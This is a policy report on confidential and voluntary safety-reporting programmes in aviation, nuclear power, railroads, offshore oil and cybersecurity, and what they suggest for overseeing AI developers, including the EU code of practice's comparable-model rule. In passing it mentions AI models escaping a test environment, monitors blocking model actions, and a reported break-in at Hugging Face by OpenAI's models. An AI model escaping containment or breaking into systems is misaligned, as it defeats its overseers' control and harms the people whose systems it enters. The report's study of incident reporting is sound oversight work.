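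Totals over time are equally hard to interpret. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. The number fell in 2020 because the pandemic had grounded a large part of the world's aircraft, not because flying had become much safer. The New York Times found that near misses in the database had more than doubled in a decade, but could not tell whether flying had become more dangerous or people had reported more, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* notes.

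Pilots and others reported 34,404 cases of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude between 1988 and 1994, and NASA has argued that at least that many must have occurred. This minimum resembles the lower bound for the group of nine developers, but it has no matching upper bound because nobody knows how many overshoots went unreported. A minimum can be enough to show that a problem needs attention, but not whether an airline that files few reports has few problems. For the same reason, ranking AI developers by the number of incidents they disclose could penalise the developer that looked hardest for them.

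### NAOMS

To estimate how often dangerous events happen, NASA also surveyed pilots who had not volunteered a report. From April 2001 to December 2004, trained interviewers for its National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS) telephoned randomly chosen pilots and asked how much they had flown recently and how often events such as bird strikes and near collisions had happened in that time. SpaceNews puts the number of pilots at 29,000.

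About 80% of the pilots agreed to the half-hour interview, according to a congressman quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA*. With that response rate, the upper and lower bounds on the share of sampled pilots who had experienced a given event are 20 percentage points apart. The equivalent gap is 70 points for the companies that the Foundation Model Transparency Index contacted in 2025. The interviewers also asked about a fixed list of events, so pilots did not have to decide whether an event was worth reporting.

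Because the survey recorded both events and flying time, analysts could calculate rates. If pilots reported 30 near collisions per 100,000 hours one year, NASA could compare that rate with those of other years. ASRS reports cannot provide such rates, because nobody knows how many hours the people who filed nothing flew without trouble.

The survey produced higher counts than other sources. The Associated Press reported, in an article reproduced by NASA Watch, that near collisions and runway interference occurred "far more frequently than previously recognized", and that NASA had withheld the results of the $11.3 million study over concerns that they would upset travellers and hurt airlines' profits. AeroSafety World's *Questionnaire Trouble* (2009) suggests that the results would probably have stayed obscure if the Associated Press had not requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

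After the story came out in October 2007, NASA released part of the data on December 31, with many details removed. It said it needed to protect the pilots' confidentiality. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, shared that concern but noted that other agencies have ways of giving sensitive data to suitable researchers. NASA could presumably have done the same, which would also have let outsiders check its work sooner.

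A committee of outside aviation and survey experts examined the survey's methods and public data in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). According to SpaceNews, the committee found the survey too flawed for anyone to use its results to assess the safety of air travel.

Some pilots gave implausible figures for their flights and hours, and many rounded to numbers ending in 0 or 5. The National Academies, of which the council was part, considered these problems a serious threat to the data's accuracy. In the example above, if pilots overstated their flying time by 25%, the rate of near collisions would appear to be 24 per 100,000 hours instead of 30. The committee could not fully examine such errors because NASA had removed so much from the public version of the data.

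The sample also over-represented flying in wide-body aircraft, which tend to make long flights and so spend less of their time near runways. A companion survey of general aviation (most flying outside the airlines) mixed different kinds of operation and did not collect the information needed to separate them.

Sampling pilots instead of flights can also count the same event more than once. Suppose interviewers reach one pilot in ten. On average, a near collision between two airliners with two pilots each will produce 0.4 reports, while a near miss involving a pilot flying alone will produce 0.1. Multiplying all the reports by ten would count the first event four times. Analysts can correct for this if they know who was in each cockpit, but some of the extra events in NAOMS may have been the same events reported twice.

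The GAO was less critical of the survey. It found that NASA had planned it according to generally accepted principles, with memory experiments and a large field trial, but agreed that the data might not represent all the pilots NASA wanted to study. The survey's designers said the data were good enough to analyse. The high counts probably reflect both real gaps in the other sources and errors in the survey, but nobody has established how much each contributed.

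NAOMS largely solved the problem of selective silence but had problems with the accuracy of the answers. NASA never fixed the questionnaire, because it handed the survey to the Air Line Pilots Association in 2005, and the union replaced the telephone interviews with cheaper internet surveys.

An AI evaluator could borrow the design by interviewing a random sample of a developer's employees, since each large developer has hundreds or thousands of them. If a company reports that it restricts access to unreleased models, but a third of the engineers interviewed say they can use one without permission, the evaluator has learned something the company did not report. The company would have to allow the interviews, and employees would need to believe that their managers could not identify them.

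### ASIAS

People forget things and misjudge distances, so airlines also learn from recorders on their aircraft, which log speed, altitude, engine settings and other data throughout each flight. Software can search these records for signs of trouble, such as an aircraft flying too fast shortly before landing, even if the pilots never report it.

One airline may see a rare problem only once or twice, so in 2007 the FAA and the industry began to pool flight data and employees' safety reports in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The nonprofit MITRE holds and analyses the data. If an airline finds that 12 of every 1,000 landings follow an unstable approach, it can compare this with the average for all members, which might be 5, but it cannot see any particular competitor's figure.

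The members' agreements restrict how anyone can use the pool. A board of government and industry representatives approves the studies, which may be done only to improve safety. The FAA sees combined results, not each airline's error rate. A separate federal rule bars the FAA from using flight data that an airline recorded under an approved programme for enforcement, except for crimes or deliberate acts.

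These rules encourage airlines to take part, but they also limit what outsiders learn. A passenger or a journalist might find out that the average is 5 in 1,000, but not which airline has a rate of 12 in 1,000. The average is also a poor estimate for an airline outside the pool, because the airlines that joined already had the equipment and staff to monitor their flights. A regulator that wants to know about a particular airline has to inspect it.

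Pooling works less well for small or unusual groups. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes the business aviation part of ASIAS, which then held about 12,000 voluntary reports and data from about 17,000 flights. Together, the operators had more than 50 aircraft models, and some had only one aircraft. If only one operator flies a certain model, a report that names the model also identifies the operator. NASA removed the make and model from all ASRS records until 1995.

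Almost every report from an AI developer would risk revealing its source. If two companies publish a combined average, each can use its own figure to work out the other's. If three do, any two can work out the third's by sharing their figures. A detailed account of how a model escaped a test environment would probably identify its developer to anyone who follows the field, even without a name. A pool of nine developers would have to remove more detail than the aviation program ASIAS does, or restrict the detailed version to a few trusted readers.

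### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The companies that ran America's other reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, though no law required them to. Jack Devanney, who writes in favour of nuclear power, traces their motive to the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on compensation for nuclear accidents. If the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible plant's insurance, the owners of all the other large reactors have to contribute, up to a fixed amount for each reactor. Each company can therefore lose money through another's carelessness.

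Nuclear plant operators also had political reasons to worry about one another, since a second serious accident could have turned the public against every plant in the country. In its published account of INPO, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, says the industry recognized that each company's actions affect all the others.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years rather than relying on voluntary reports. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other plants. They watch people work in the control room, read maintenance records, interview managers and compare what they find with INPO's written standards. The loaned staff know from their own jobs where operators take shortcuts, and they go home with ideas for their own plants. INPO also accredits training programmes and circulates analyses of incidents. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's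 *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO's board consists of utility executives, advised by 9 to 15 people, mostly from outside the industry.

After the visit, INPO gives the plant a detailed report and a rating from 1, the best, to 5. It publishes neither, but the chief executives of other nuclear companies learn the ratings. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that executives must attend a meeting to discuss the evaluations. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes the ratings being shown to the whole room beside each company's name. A chief executive with a poor rating is therefore present when competitors, who might have to help pay for an accident, see it.

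Chief executives' attention matters because they control budgets and can replace a plant's managers. Michael Morris, then head of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he was always clear about what was going on at the company's two nuclear reactors but less clear about two of its coal-fired units. An AI developer's chief executive might likewise pay more attention to a safety rating that other chief executives discuss in person than to a questionnaire that a junior employee fills in.

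Insurance adds a financial penalty. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, covers damage to their plants and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. INPO membership is voluntary in principle, but Devanney says it would be almost impossible to insure an American plant outside INPO. This makes it hard for a company to stay silent, and helps explain why every American nuclear operator takes part, while some confidential programmes in other industries have attracted few firms.

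### The regulator's access

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has its own inspectors, who work full-time at every plant and publish their findings. They can also read INPO's evaluations at the plants, generally without taking copies. In 1990 two members of Congress asked for a review of the relationship between the two organisations. GAO (1991) records their view that INPO's evaluations can be useful to the regulator if it uses them properly. Improper use might include skipping an inspection because INPO had already visited.

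The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and INPO still work closely together. They jointly prepared the Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention* (2026), the country's official account of its nuclear safety for other governments to review. This cooperation gives the regulator information it might otherwise miss, but it could also make the regulator reluctant to criticise INPO.

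INPO has sometimes needed the regulator's help. For years it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without persuading the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to make the necessary changes. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. The plant stopped earning money, and INPO's president then sent Philadelphia Electric a damning assessment of its management. The company's top executives left early the next year. Rees cites this as evidence that peer pressure in the industry depended on a regulator that could close a plant.

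### Evidence on INPO's effect

American nuclear plants improved greatly after INPO was founded. In 1980 the average reactor produced less than 60% of the electricity it could have generated at full power all year, and by the early 2000s it produced about 90%. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which happen when a safety system detects a problem, fell from about seven per reactor a year to less than one.

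It is much harder to say how much of this was due to INPO. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, credits the previous 20 years of improvement to the companies' own safety culture, a strong regulator, INPO and the regulator's decision to focus on the largest risks. All four probably contributed, but they were present over the same period, and the report does not separate their effects.

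INPO inspected every plant, so a researcher cannot compare inspected plants with similar uninspected ones. Comparing the years before and after 1979 would not isolate INPO's effect either, because the regulator also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island.

In the late 1990s several states deregulated their electricity markets, and companies that specialised in nuclear power bought many reactors. An idle reactor then cost its owner more in lost sales. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% increase in reactors' operating performance, mostly because shutdowns became shorter. The economist Catherine Hausman found no evidence that safety got worse at the plants that were sold.

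Several troubled American plants closed in the 1990s, which also improved the averages. If nine plants each have one unplanned shutdown a year and a tenth has 11, the average is two. If the tenth plant closes permanently, the average falls to one, although none of the remaining plants has improved.

INPO's ratings could provide better evidence. If plants with poor ratings went on to have more serious incidents than plants with good ones, the evaluators must have been detecting real differences in safety. If a plant's performance improved faster after a visit than before, the visit would seem to have helped. INPO could run these tests itself, but outsiders cannot check the results while the ratings are confidential. The case for INPO therefore rests largely on Rees's history, the opinions of people in the industry, and the plausible idea that experienced operators are good at spotting one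 another's mistakes. This is reasonable evidence that INPO helped, but it does not show how much.

### Does secrecy protect weak plants?

People who live near a nuclear plant cannot find out its INPO rating. Critics object that this protects bad managers from the people with the most to lose. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign run by the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for reports INPO had given it about incidents at plants. The commission refused, and in 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal, ruling that the government could withhold commercial information that a company had supplied voluntarily and would not normally publish.

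INPO's defenders reply that its inspectors need plant staff to speak openly. An operator who expects an admission to appear in the newspaper or in court will say less. Inspectors might also soften their criticism of a competitor's plant if it could end up in a lawsuit. And the public still has some information, because the regulator publishes its own inspections.

This is a good argument for keeping interviews and draft findings secret. It is a weaker argument for keeping the final rating secret, because the rating does not reveal who said what, although a plant might fight harder over a rating that its neighbours would see. Time may also reduce the harm from publication. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2020) released a file of INPO evaluations from 1981 to 1983, including a 52-page evaluation of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. By then they were too old to help anyone judge the plants'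 current safety, but releasing them after five years instead of nearly forty might have helped researchers.

Even when assessments are published, a weak plant can go unnoticed. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had, over years, eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO had not caught the damage during its confidential visits, and the regulator had rated the plant a good performer in its public assessments.

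### Conditions for confidential reporting

Analysts use ASRS and ASIAS to learn from recurring events. When thousands of pilots file reports each month, analysts can recognise a confusing runway sign from several separate accounts, and any one pilot's report is hard to pick out. AI developers have had few publicly known serious incidents. They probably have many more minor ones, such as a monitoring system blocking something a model tried to do, and a reporting programme would produce lessons faster if it collected those too.

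Reporters also have to trust the recipient. Pilots could trust NASA because it could not punish them, and INPO belonged to the companies it inspected. But an organisation that depends on its members, as INPO did, may hesitate to offend them. NASA avoided this problem because the FAA paid for the programme, so no airline could cut its funding. An AI evaluator that gets access only by invitation is in a position similar to INPO's.

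Both arrangements worked alongside a regulator that could find problems in other ways. A pilot has more reason to file a report within ten days if the FAA might discover the mistake anyway, and Philadelphia Electric ignored INPO until the regulator intervened. If the EU's AI Office offered developers lower fines for prompt confidential reports, a company would have little reason to report a problem unless it expected the office to find it anyway.

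Under the Price-Anderson Act, American nuclear companies also share the financial losses from an accident, which gives each a reason to inspect the others and to accept inspection. AI developers have no equivalent law. A serious accident at one developer might bring stricter rules for all, but it might also send that developer's customers to its competitors. Joint insurance with premiums that depended on inspections would give developers a stronger reason to care about one another's safety practices, but they would first have to agree to pay for one another's accidents.

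## Case histories: reporting programmes that firms declined to join

Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, partly because a plant outside it would find it very hard to get insurance. Most voluntary reporting programmes have no comparable way to press firms to join, and some have spent years trying to recruit the companies they most need. These include three American programmes, which cover railroads, offshore oil and gas, and cyberattacks.

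### The railroads' close-call system

The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) lets railroad workers report mistakes and hazards that could have caused an accident, such as a train missing a temporary speed limit. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, began it as a pilot in 2007 and fully launched it in 2014. It is modelled on aviation's reporting system, and NASA handles the reports for both.

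A railroad joins the close call system by signing an agreement with the FRA and usually with its unions. GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022) describes the reporting process. A worker typically has three working days to file a report. NASA removes identifying details and, after at least 30 days, passes the report to a team of managers, workers' representatives and an FRA inspector, who recommend fixes.

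In return, the railroad may not discipline the worker, and the FRA will not penalise either. The protection does not cover injuries, accidents that cause damage above a threshold ($11,300 in 2022), releases of hazardous material, alcohol or drug use, deliberate violations, or anything a manager saw.

In August 2022, 23 of the country's nearly 800 railroads were members.

| Type of railroad | Number in the US | Members | Share |
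|---|---|---|---|
| Largest freight railroads (Class I) | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Medium freight railroads (Class II) | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| Small freight railroads (Class III) | about 750 | 13 | 2% |
| Passenger railroads | 34 | 9 | 26% |

The members made up 3% of railroads but employed about 23% of the workers who could have used the system, because several of the passenger railroads are large. If an evaluator knew only the members' practices, the upper and lower bounds on the share of railroads with a given practice would be 97 percentage points apart, and the bounds on the share of workers at such railroads would be 77 points apart.

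GAO asked 14 railroads outside the programme why they had not joined. Ten of them, including all seven of the largest, said they had their own reporting systems, which ranged from anonymous telephone hotlines to systems similar to C3RS. Six objected to the limits on discipline, five said reports would arrive too late, and five doubted that the system was confidential. One small railroad said it had so few employees and incidents that anyone could guess who had written a report. A large one worried about having an FRA inspector in the room. The FRA and NASA replied that they knew of no breach of confidentiality in the programme's history.

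Some railroads had never considered joining C3RS. Of 31 non-members that answered a screening questionnaire, seven had little or no familiarity with the programme. As with the AI surveys, an outsider who assumed that every absent railroad had refused to join would be wrong about some of them.

Two of the largest railroads, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, had taken part in the pilot and then left. One of them said that the number of close calls did not seem to be falling. That is weak evidence against a reporting system, since workers can report more when they begin to trust it. A former pilot member also complained that running two systems duplicated work, and that objection is harder to dismiss.

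Joining also doesn't guarantee that anyone will report. One member had received five reports in about three years, and another had received one. Some reports contained almost no information, including one that read, in full, "I was speeding."

### The promise after East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Its cars burned, toxic gases escaped, and people within a mile had to evacuate. The following month, the seven largest freight railroads (six since a merger that April) promised to join C3RS and said they would also keep their own programmes, according to FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting*.

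By August the two sides were arguing about "known events", violations that a railroad already knows about when the worker reports them. For example, if a train runs through a misaligned switch and damages it, the crew must tell management at once, but under C3RS they can also file a report with NASA and escape discipline. Ian Jefferies, head of the Association of American Railroads, called this the crux of the dispute in a letter quoted by Fortune (2023). Progressive Railroading reports that the association had already proposed a national agreement in June, and that it was worried about employees who repeatedly used the system this way.

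The railroads had a reasonable point, since protecting a worker does not help managers detect a mistake they already know about. But the worker may be the only person who can explain why it happened. A worker who has to guess what managers know may also decide that reporting is too risky.

Known events were a small part of the programme, making up 8–10% of reports at one member railroad. But GAO heard that the review team there spent most of its meetings debating whether the workers who reported these events qualified for protection.

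In January 2024 the railroads were asking for a limit on protection for repeat violations. They said aviation's system allows discipline when someone reports the same violation twice within five years (Fortune, 2024). But aviation's limit applies to penalties from the regulator, while the railroads wanted to keep their own power to punish. Aviation's protection also covers known events, so it is a poor precedent for excluding such events altogether.

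The FRA set up a working group of railroads, unions and officials to settle the details. After two years, in March 2025, it told the members that they had "reached an impasse" and disbanded the group. One participant, an advocate writing for the Rail Passengers Association, complained that the railroads kept bringing up "repeat offenders" but never gave an example of one who had used confidential reporting to avoid legitimate discipline. CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment* reports that all the large railroads declined its interview requests.

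The two sides disagree about whether the railroads broke their promise. In January 2024 the railroads' association said their commitment was unchanged, but the conductors' union says they soon retracted it and demanded concessions (Cassity 2026). An evaluator who recorded the seven promises as seven new members in March 2023 would have been wrong about all of them for at least ten months, and would still be wrong about most of them.

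### Who has joined since

In January 2024 Norfolk Southern became the first large railroad to act, agreeing to a pilot for about 1,000 engineers and conductors in Atlanta, Elkhart and Roanoke, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's announcement. That April BNSF agreed to a one-year pilot for about 650 train dispatchers, whose union published the terms (ATDA, 2024). Together the agreements covered about 1,650 people, compared with about 90,000 eligible workers who were outside the programme in 2022.

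BNSF's pilot ended on 30 September 2025. ATDA's *C3RS pilot program to end at BNSF, but continue at NS* (2025) reports that negotiations had failed to produce an agreement despite two extensions. Norfolk Southern extended its dispatchers' pilot until 11 August 2026.

The Federal Railroad Administration's list *Participating Railroads*, last updated on 24 August 2026, has 21 entries, and Norfolk Southern's pilot is the only one for a large freight railroad. The New Orleans Public Belt Railroad was listed in March but no longer is. The total has therefore hardly changed since 2022, even though new members such as Metrolink, a passenger railroad in Southern California, have joined.

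Researchers working for the Federal Railroad Administration studied a pilot at one large railroad. They do not name the railroad, but the pilot matches Norfolk Southern's. *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) found that safety department managers were active and helpful, but that workers were slow to trust the scheme. The railroad had started other safety initiatives and dropped them after a year, and this one was also due to last 12 months. Workers at the three sites reported at different rates and often left out details that the review teams needed. A short trial can therefore produce poor results partly because it is short, and an already sceptical railroad may take those results as a reason to leave.

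Each railroad in the programme used to need a waiver from Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) regulations, which normally require a railroad to revoke the certificate of an engineer or conductor who breaks certain operating rules. The FRA's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026), a final rule published in April, ends the need for a waiver. It bars railroads from suspending or revoking a certificate over a close call that both NASA and the review team have accepted.

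The rule is unlikely to bring in the large railroads. The FRA had never refused a waiver, so the rule mainly saves paperwork. It also leaves the disputed issue, ordinary discipline such as suspension without pay, to each railroad's own agreement. Participation remains voluntary, and the agency wrote that the rule would be worthwhile even if no more railroads joined.

### SafeOCS

SafeOCS collects reports about hazards in oil and gas work on the US Outer Continental Shelf, the federal waters off the coast. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the offshore regulator, agreed to set it up in August 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. To reassure companies, BSEE had the Bureau of Transportation Statistics run it.

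Companies send their reports directly to this statistical agency. A federal law, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, lets the agency use them only for statistics, so BSEE cannot use a report as evidence against the company that filed it. The agency publishes only combined results. On paper, this protects companies more than C3RS does, because no one from the regulator sits on a team that reads the individual reports.

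SafeOCS has two compulsory parts, both for equipment failures, and a voluntary part for near misses and other safety events. Near-miss reporting opened in May 2015. Slides from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics suggest that three years later companies were still reporting only what regulations required.

The agency then tried starting with a few companies. In January 2018 it formed a planning team for a pilot with nine operators, drilling contractors and service firms, which helped decide what data to collect (described in JPT, an oil industry journal). The pilot ended in 2019, and the programme has since been open to every company working on the shelf. According to OMB.report, the government's approval for the reporting form expired in November 2021, and the government did not renew it until March 2023.

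It is hard to find out how many companies take part in SafeOCS. BSEE (2018) announced that participation had risen from 3% to 59%, but didn't say what these were percentages of. The announcement came with a report on equipment failures, which operators have had to disclose to SafeOCS since 2016. Much of the rise may therefore have come from this legal requirement, so the figure does not show that 59% of companies volunteered their near misses.

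Even the counts for compulsory reporting are ambiguous. In the Gulf of Mexico, 14 of 20 active rig operators reported failures for part of 2016 (Safety+Health's *Annual report details offshore drilling equipment failures, calls for data sharing*), and 18 of 25 operators did in 2017 (Petroleum News' *Blowout preventer safety report from BSEE*). An outsider cannot tell from the 2017 count whether the other seven operators broke the rule or had no failures to report.

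*About ISD*, the official description of the voluntary part of SafeOCS, gives neither the number of participating companies nor their share of production. The share of companies that join could be very different from the share of production they represent, because a few large companies can account for most of an industry's output. If five of 25 operators produce 80% of the oil and only those five join, the programme covers 20% of firms and 80% of production. If the other 20 join instead, the percentages are reversed, and in either case the programme could truthfully advertise the higher one.

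Some figures exist for a similar scheme that the industry runs, the Center for Offshore Safety. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) calculates that the companies reporting to it accounted for about 60% of the hours worked on the shelf in 2019 and just over two-thirds in 2020. By 2024 its members accounted for 78% of activity. By comparison, BSEE's compulsory reports on injuries and working hours have covered at least 99% since 2014.

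Members' share of hours worked can also be a poor guide to their share of incidents. Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, makes this point and notes that the companies outside the scheme in 2024 included Cox, which had by far the most violations that year. If members did 78% of the work and non-members had three times as many incidents per hour, members would have only 54% of the incidents, and an analyst who relied on their reports would miss nearly half.

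Results also varied among the scheme's members. In 2021 the operators reported completing an average of 89% of their planned critical maintenance, inspection and testing, but individual figures ranged from 72% to 100%, so the average is a poor guide to any single operator.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

Automated Indicator Sharing is a free service that the US Department of Homeland Security launched in 2016. Companies and government bodies use it to exchange technical signs of cyberattacks, such as an attacker's internet address. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over information they share under its rules.

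Most participants have been free riders, receiving everyone else's warnings without contributing any. Sharing a warning takes staff time and may reveal that an attacker breached the participant's own systems, while the benefit goes to other organisations. If everyone waits for others to contribute, participants receive little and have less reason to stay connected.

In 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the service had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that the number of participants had also fallen. A major contributor had stopped sharing because of security concerns, and the agency in charge had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. When a few contributors supply most of the data, losing one can reduce the amount of data shared far more than it reduces membership.

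The liability protection was in force throughout that decline, so a lack of it cannot explain why sharing collapsed. The protection has since become less dependable, because Congress let the 2015 act expire at the end of September 2025 and revived it about six weeks later only for a short period. A company that has to build software and get its lawyers' approval before sharing anything would want to know that the protection will last longer.

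### Do the firms that stay out differ?

The railroads that joined clearly differed from those that declined in ways anyone can see. Passenger railroads, many of them public bodies, were far more likely to join than freight railroads, and the largest freight companies stayed out as a group. An evaluator who used the members as a peer group for BNSF in 2022 would have compared it mainly with commuter lines and very small freight companies.

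It is less clear whether the railroads that stay out are less safe. A 2024 FRA analysis, described by CBS News, found that members had about 20% fewer accidents per million train-miles after joining, while the rate at non-members fell by 3% over the same period. C3RS may have caused the difference. But managers at the railroads that joined may already have been working on safety, and passenger railroads may have improved for reasons that do not apply to freight. The analysis compares changes over time, so it does not show which group was safer to begin with.

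The offshore company with the most violations was outside the industry's scheme, as we would expect if companies with poor safety records tend not to join. But the same blog lists important operators such as LLOG and W&T among the non-members, and one bad company is weak evidence about the rest. There seems to be no published study of whether members of SafeOCS's voluntary programme manage safety better than non-members, or whether contributors to Automated Indicator Sharing manage security better than companies that share nothing.

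The offshore regulator could probably find out whether the companies that joined are typical. It inspects companies whether or not they volunteer reports, and it has nearly complete data on injuries and hours worked, so it could compare the violation and injury rates of companies that joined with those of companies that did not, adjusting for the kind of work they do. Evaluators of AI developers cannot do this yet because they have almost no safety data that every developer must provide. Even a few compulsory questions would help them judge whether the developers that answer voluntary surveys are typical.

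### What moves firms to join

All three programmes offered legal protection and still struggled to recruit or keep participants. Companies might have shared even less without it, but none of the programmes ever ran without protection, so there is no basis for comparison. Who receives the protection also matters. C3RS mainly protects workers, but the railroad decides whether to join and has to give up some of its power to punish. The railroad's own protection from FRA penalties was evidently not enough to make up for this.

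Compulsory reporting gets much higher coverage, such as the 99% for offshore injuries and hours. Near-miss reports are harder to compel because a regulator often can't know that a near miss happened. A rule can also let firms comply without joining an external programme. Since 2020, federal rules have required the largest freight railroads to have a system through which employees can report hazards. FRA officials hoped this would lead more of them to join C3RS, but an internal system satisfies the rule, and the large railroads already had one.

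Public pressure after the East Palestine derailment drew promises from the railroads within weeks, but it produced only two limited trials within 15 months, one of which has ended. The FRA kept the programme voluntary, so no one has shown that a credible threat of compulsory membership would have achieved more.

Unions pressed the large railroads to join but could not force them to. Unions can also keep a programme from working by withdrawing from it. Amtrak was a member in 2016, but its unions had temporarily pulled out during a dispute over contracts and a new zero-tolerance policy. That April, an Amtrak train hit a backhoe on the track near Chester, Pennsylvania, and killed two workers. Federal investigators found more than two dozen unsafe conditions and said a programme like C3RS could have prevented the accident.

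Reducing the work involved seems to have helped persuade some small railroads to join. In 2022 the FRA began paying a nonprofit, the Short Line Safety Institute, to review reports for several small railroads at once. The arrangement also makes it harder to tell who wrote a report, because the reviewers are not the reporter's own managers. Three railroads had joined this way by that summer, and a fourth has since. These numbers are small, but only 13 small freight railroads belonged to the whole programme at the time.

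Useful information also attracts some firms. Seven of the eight members that GAO interviewed said C3RS had alerted them to problems they would not otherwise have known about. But since 2021 anyone has been able to search NASA's public database without joining, and by September 2022 it held more than 17,500 anonymised reports. GAO recommended sharing more trends and success stories with the rest of the industry to show non-members the programme's benefits. That may persuade some railroads to join, but it also lets others benefit more without joining, as Automated Indicator Sharing did.

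Joining a reporting programme gives a firm reports from its own workers, which it cannot get as an outsider. The largest railroads thought their hotlines already provided these, although the unions say that fear of retaliation keeps workers from using the hotlines. Large AI developers would be in a similar position if someone proposed a shared pool of incident reports. They have the most incidents to contribute and the best internal records, so their membership would benefit the pool more than it benefited them. Its organisers could withhold the detailed reports from any developer that contributed nothing, but then the developers with the weakest safety teams might never see the warnings.

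## Legal and policy texts on reporting and inference in AI

Laws in Europe and some American states require AI developers to report certain safety information, whereas railroads and offshore oil companies could mostly choose whether to report their close calls. Some of these laws, and some of the developers' own policies, also set out when a company may rely on a comparison with another model or company.

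### The EU rule on comparable models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

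A developer can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code, which came out on 10 July 2025, and the European Commission then endorsed it as adequate (the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the history and lists the signatories). Under the code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*), a developer can skip some checks on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

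The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the chapter came out, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The developer making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
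3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant quick benchmark, apart from negligible errors and small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
3. It has no known differences from the reference model that could materially raise the risk.

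If the developer is uncertain about the reference model or the measurements, it has to allow "a sufficiently wide safety margin", but the code does not specify how wide.

Suppose a reference model scores 40, 55 and 62 on three tests of hacking ability, and a new model scores 30, 50 and 66. The new model's average is lower (48.7 against 52.3), but the model still fails the benchmark condition unless the developer can show that the four-point gain on the third test does not matter. This condition is much stricter than the nearest-match method described earlier.

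The visibility condition is the main reason a developer can seldom use a rival's closed model as its reference. The code assumes that a developer has enough visibility into its own models, and into any other model for which it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model). OpenAI and Anthropic do not have this information about each other's closed models. The code does not expressly rule out other ways of showing visibility, but a company that knows a rival's model only through a public interface and a model card can't tell how the rival built it or how the model behaves with its safeguards removed.

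The results of the two companies' 2025 cross-tests, for example, could help with the benchmark condition, but not much with the others.

A rival's downloadable model is a more realistic reference because anyone can examine its parameters, although the developer may still lack details about its training. The easiest case is a model from before July 2025, because it does not need to have gone through the code's risk assessment, but it would be useful only for a new model that is no more capable. The rule seems best suited to a company that releases a smaller or slightly changed version of its own model.

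A model that qualifies does not need independent outside evaluators before release. Its developer also does not have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. The developer still has to run its own tests and explain to the AI Office why the comparison holds. The public therefore gets less evidence about a model once its developer has judged it similar to another, and fewer outsiders can notice if that judgement is wrong.

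If the reference model turns out to be less safe than the developer thought, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the steps it skipped. The code is unclear on whether a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one. If it can, after five successive models that each score 2% higher than the last, the newest would score about 10% above the only one that outsiders had tested.

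Samwald and colleagues set a lower standard for learning from a rival's safety failures than for relying on its good results. They define a "similar model" as one that a developer assumes to be similar based on whatever public or private information it has. A developer may have to reassess its safety framework early if a serious incident or near miss involving such a model suggests that its own models pose unacceptable risks. So the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models could give another signatory reason to re-examine its framework, but a good test result from OpenAI would not let that signatory skip its own outside evaluation. This asymmetry is sensible because an unnecessary review usually does less harm than false reassurance.

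The code also exempts developers from its security commitments for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. A thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. The developer can test the downloadable model directly, so the comparison requires no assumption about a rival's safety practices.

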